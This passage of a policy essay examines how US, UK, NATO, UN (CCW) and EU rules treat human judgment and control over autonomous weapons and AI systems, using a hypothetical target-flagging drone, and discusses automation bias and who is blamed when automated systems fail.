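Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody arguably has to judge each one. If the attack begins when the operator switches on the drones for an hour, one judgement might cover many strikes. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle the matter.

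A judgement made in advance also has to hold for every strike it permits. In the empty road example, the operator could forbid attacks within 200 metres of any house and set the permission to expire after an hour. These limits would rule out some lawful attacks, but they would still permit a strike if a family drove down the road after 40 minutes.

### The United States

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to confirm each target. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

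In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that human judgment requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. In the drone case, limits set in advance could therefore be enough.

The directive does contain a handover rule. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone that drifted off the cleared road would have to stop its attack or ask the operator for input.

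Most autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in both reviews, along with the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They check, among other things, whether the design allows for appropriate human judgment, whether testing has shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

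Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and which have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exemption that the Pentagon added in 2023;
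- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The search drones fall under the first exemption if they can attack only after the operator approves. They must also be unable to pick a new target on their own when the radio link fails. If they had a mode for attacking without approval, they would need the senior reviews, even if the operator rarely used that mode.

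The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress. Congress can then object, but reporting a waiver doesn't block it. The act also did not turn the directive's standard into a legal duty to confirm targets.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reports that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 and that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the new version will keep the senior reviews or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

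The AI Guardrails Act, a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to her summary. The summary leaves open whether an officer who authorises an hour-long mission has authorised every death in it, which is the most important question for the drones.

Slotkin's bill followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should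 not decide which lawful uses to permit. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

Both sides said they opposed weapons without human involvement, so they disagreed mainly about who sets the limit and who can change it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI described its agreement with the Pentagon, which bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because the directive calls for human judgment and permits autonomous weapons, this clause may exclude very little, and it would exclude even less if the Pentagon loosened its policy.

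### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a UK Ministry of Defence policy, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It gives two examples of such involvement: a person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might control it by setting its operating limits. The second would let the drones attack on the empty road without a person approving each target.

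That makes the 2026 debate harder to interpret. Semafor reports that British officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the published policy does not clearly contain one. Letting weapons choose their own targets would conflict more directly with British governments' repeated statements that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

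Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, also criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry couldn't show that a weapon with less human supervision had caused no more harm than its predecessor, which makes it harder to justify relaxing the human check.

NATO has no rule of its own on confirming targets. Its AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, lists six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each ally decides what is appropriate, so one could require human confirmation for a drone that another flies without it. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating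 whether to relax their limits.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as Anews reports.

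Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed that states negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his plan set aside 15 days for negotiation in each of the two years. A month later, the conference kept the two-year timetable but did not promise a protocol. It agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

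Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later the number had passed 70 (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). During the review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed that negotiations begin (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

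In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The committee asked for "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding, which may explain why many more states supported the resolution than have supported the campaign for a treaty. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support.

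Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States also wanted flexibility in the text on human judgment. The article covers the latest agreed text, which the expert group adopted in September. The text isn't binding, but it is the likely starting point for the next two years of work.

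EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the text's definition of these weapons, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its human operator. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, the search drones might qualify if their software has a mode that doesn't need approval, even while an operator approves every attack.

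The definition could also reach well beyond the drones. Earlier drafts covered only parts that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the new wording requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a network in which different sensors may find and check the target each time. Nobody could say in advance which sensors belonged to the weapon, or which ones a state had to include when it reviewed the weapon's legality.

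The September text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). An earlier version would also have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The United States and Russia had that provision removed, according to The Washington Post's account in IANS. The remaining text probably allows an operator to set limits in advance.

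The two countries also succeeded in removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is awkward for the United States, because three of these four appear in the NATO principles it has endorsed. Perhaps it accepts them as policies it can interpret for itself, but not in a text that might become a treaty.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's specific measures for exercising human control and its requirement for realistic testing. It also wanted any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

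The ICRC's rules would not require a human to approve every target the drones attack. The drones could attack rocket launchers within preset limits, provided that the operator could anticipate and limit the effects. They could not attack soldiers, who might be wounded or trying to surrender, or a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. A civilian vehicle's status can change before the strike, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank's status does not change in this way, so a decision made an hour ago to attack one is less likely to be out of date.

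This division is clear and practical, but it doesn't protect the farmer whose tractor the detector classifies as a launcher, which is why the lost reliability requirements matter. After the November conference, the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

### Civilian law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on what human oversight should involve. It doesn't cover the search drones, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, which sets out the oversight requirements, applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, recruitment and education.

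Under Article 14, a company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The article requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a veto or general supervision may sometimes be enough. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

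A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks should keep the first person's answer from biasing the second's, but the article doesn't say that the two people need different evidence. If lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, EU or national law can also waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

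Naming automation bias in a law is useful, but awareness alone is weak protection against it. The doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong suggestions. A company could meet the law's wording by putting a warning in the manual, but a regulator who took the word "effectively" seriously might ask how many errors planted as a test the overseers caught.

The article's duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. It will therefore be some time before anyone can see how regulators interpret the article.

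### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Campaigners for a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", a term that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that covers reviews of new weapons. Article 36 (2016) lists four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability.

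"Appropriate human judgment", the American term, doesn't specify any of these, although Directive 3000.09 has its own requirements for testing and training. Judgment can also end when the commander activates the weapon, whereas control suggests that a person can still affect what happens afterwards. The two terms could apply to the drones as follows:

| Arrangement | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control |
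|---|---|---|
| The operator checks each flag for 30 seconds, with a map and radio reports | Yes | Yes |
| The operator approves each flag in five seconds, without knowing the reason for it | Doubtful | No, since the operator lacks information and time |
| The drones attack launchers on the empty road for an hour, while the operator can stop them | Probably, after senior review | Probably, if tests show that the detector is reliable there |
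| The same, but with no radio link after launch | Possibly, after senior review | Doubtful, since nobody can intervene |
| The drones attack everything they flag in the original search area | No | No |

These are interpretations, because neither term has an official test. The two terms give the same answer more often than the political argument suggests, and both depend on more than whether somebody pressed "yes". They differ most over a weapon that nobody can call back.

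Supporters of "appropriate" argue that no single amount of control suits both a missile defence system and a drone over a town. Critics answer that a state can call almost any arrangement appropriate. "Meaningful" has a similar weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call meaningful human control a placeholder that still needs precise content. They suggest deriving that content from the reasons for having a person there, which are to catch the machine's failures, to be accountable for the result, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force.

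The expert group in Geneva tried to combine the terms. Its 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations then argued over what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The September 2026 text kept both "judgment" and "control". States that disagree about confirmation can probably all accept this wording, which helps diplomats reach consensus but gives drone designers little guidance.

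### Who gets the blame?

A rule that requires a human in an automated system can leave that person with the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the mistakes of operators and pilots who were dealing with confusing automated systems.

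The drone operator could easily end up in this position. If a commander orders the operator to hurry through all 180 flags, wrong attacks rise from 12 to 45 an hour. The order accounts for the 33 additional attacks, but the record shows the operator's "yes" beside all 45.

Sometimes the person supervising an automated system deserves part of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. The car's safety driver could have braked if she had been watching, but US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and the investigators found that it had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. The safety driver, the only one to face criminal charges, later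 pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

Green (2022) extends the criticism to the law in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. A government that could not otherwise justify using the system can point to the official who checks each result, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

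One argument for keeping a person in the decision is that removing them could leave nobody responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake by the machine's user may not be a crime. A person who must confirm an attack is easy to identify, but that is a poor reason to punish them. Even without an operator's confirmation, commanders can be liable for crimes they should have prevented, and a state owes reparation for its forces' violations whether or not a court convicts anyone.

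Another reply is that Green's evidence concerns oversight as organisations usually practise it. The careful drone operator prevents most of the wrong attacks, so a well-designed check can be worth having. Green accepts that human involvement may help in some cases, but before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using one is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A military could not publish every detail of a targeting system, but it could give the same evidence to a legislature or an independent inspector.

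Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers should state what they want the person to do. The person might correct errors, slow a process down, preserve the dignity of those affected or take responsibility, and each job needs different conditions. If a drone operator is there to correct errors, the law should guarantee time, separate evidence and the authority to refuse. If the purpose is accountability, the record should also name whoever set the pace, chose the detector and decided what the operator could see.
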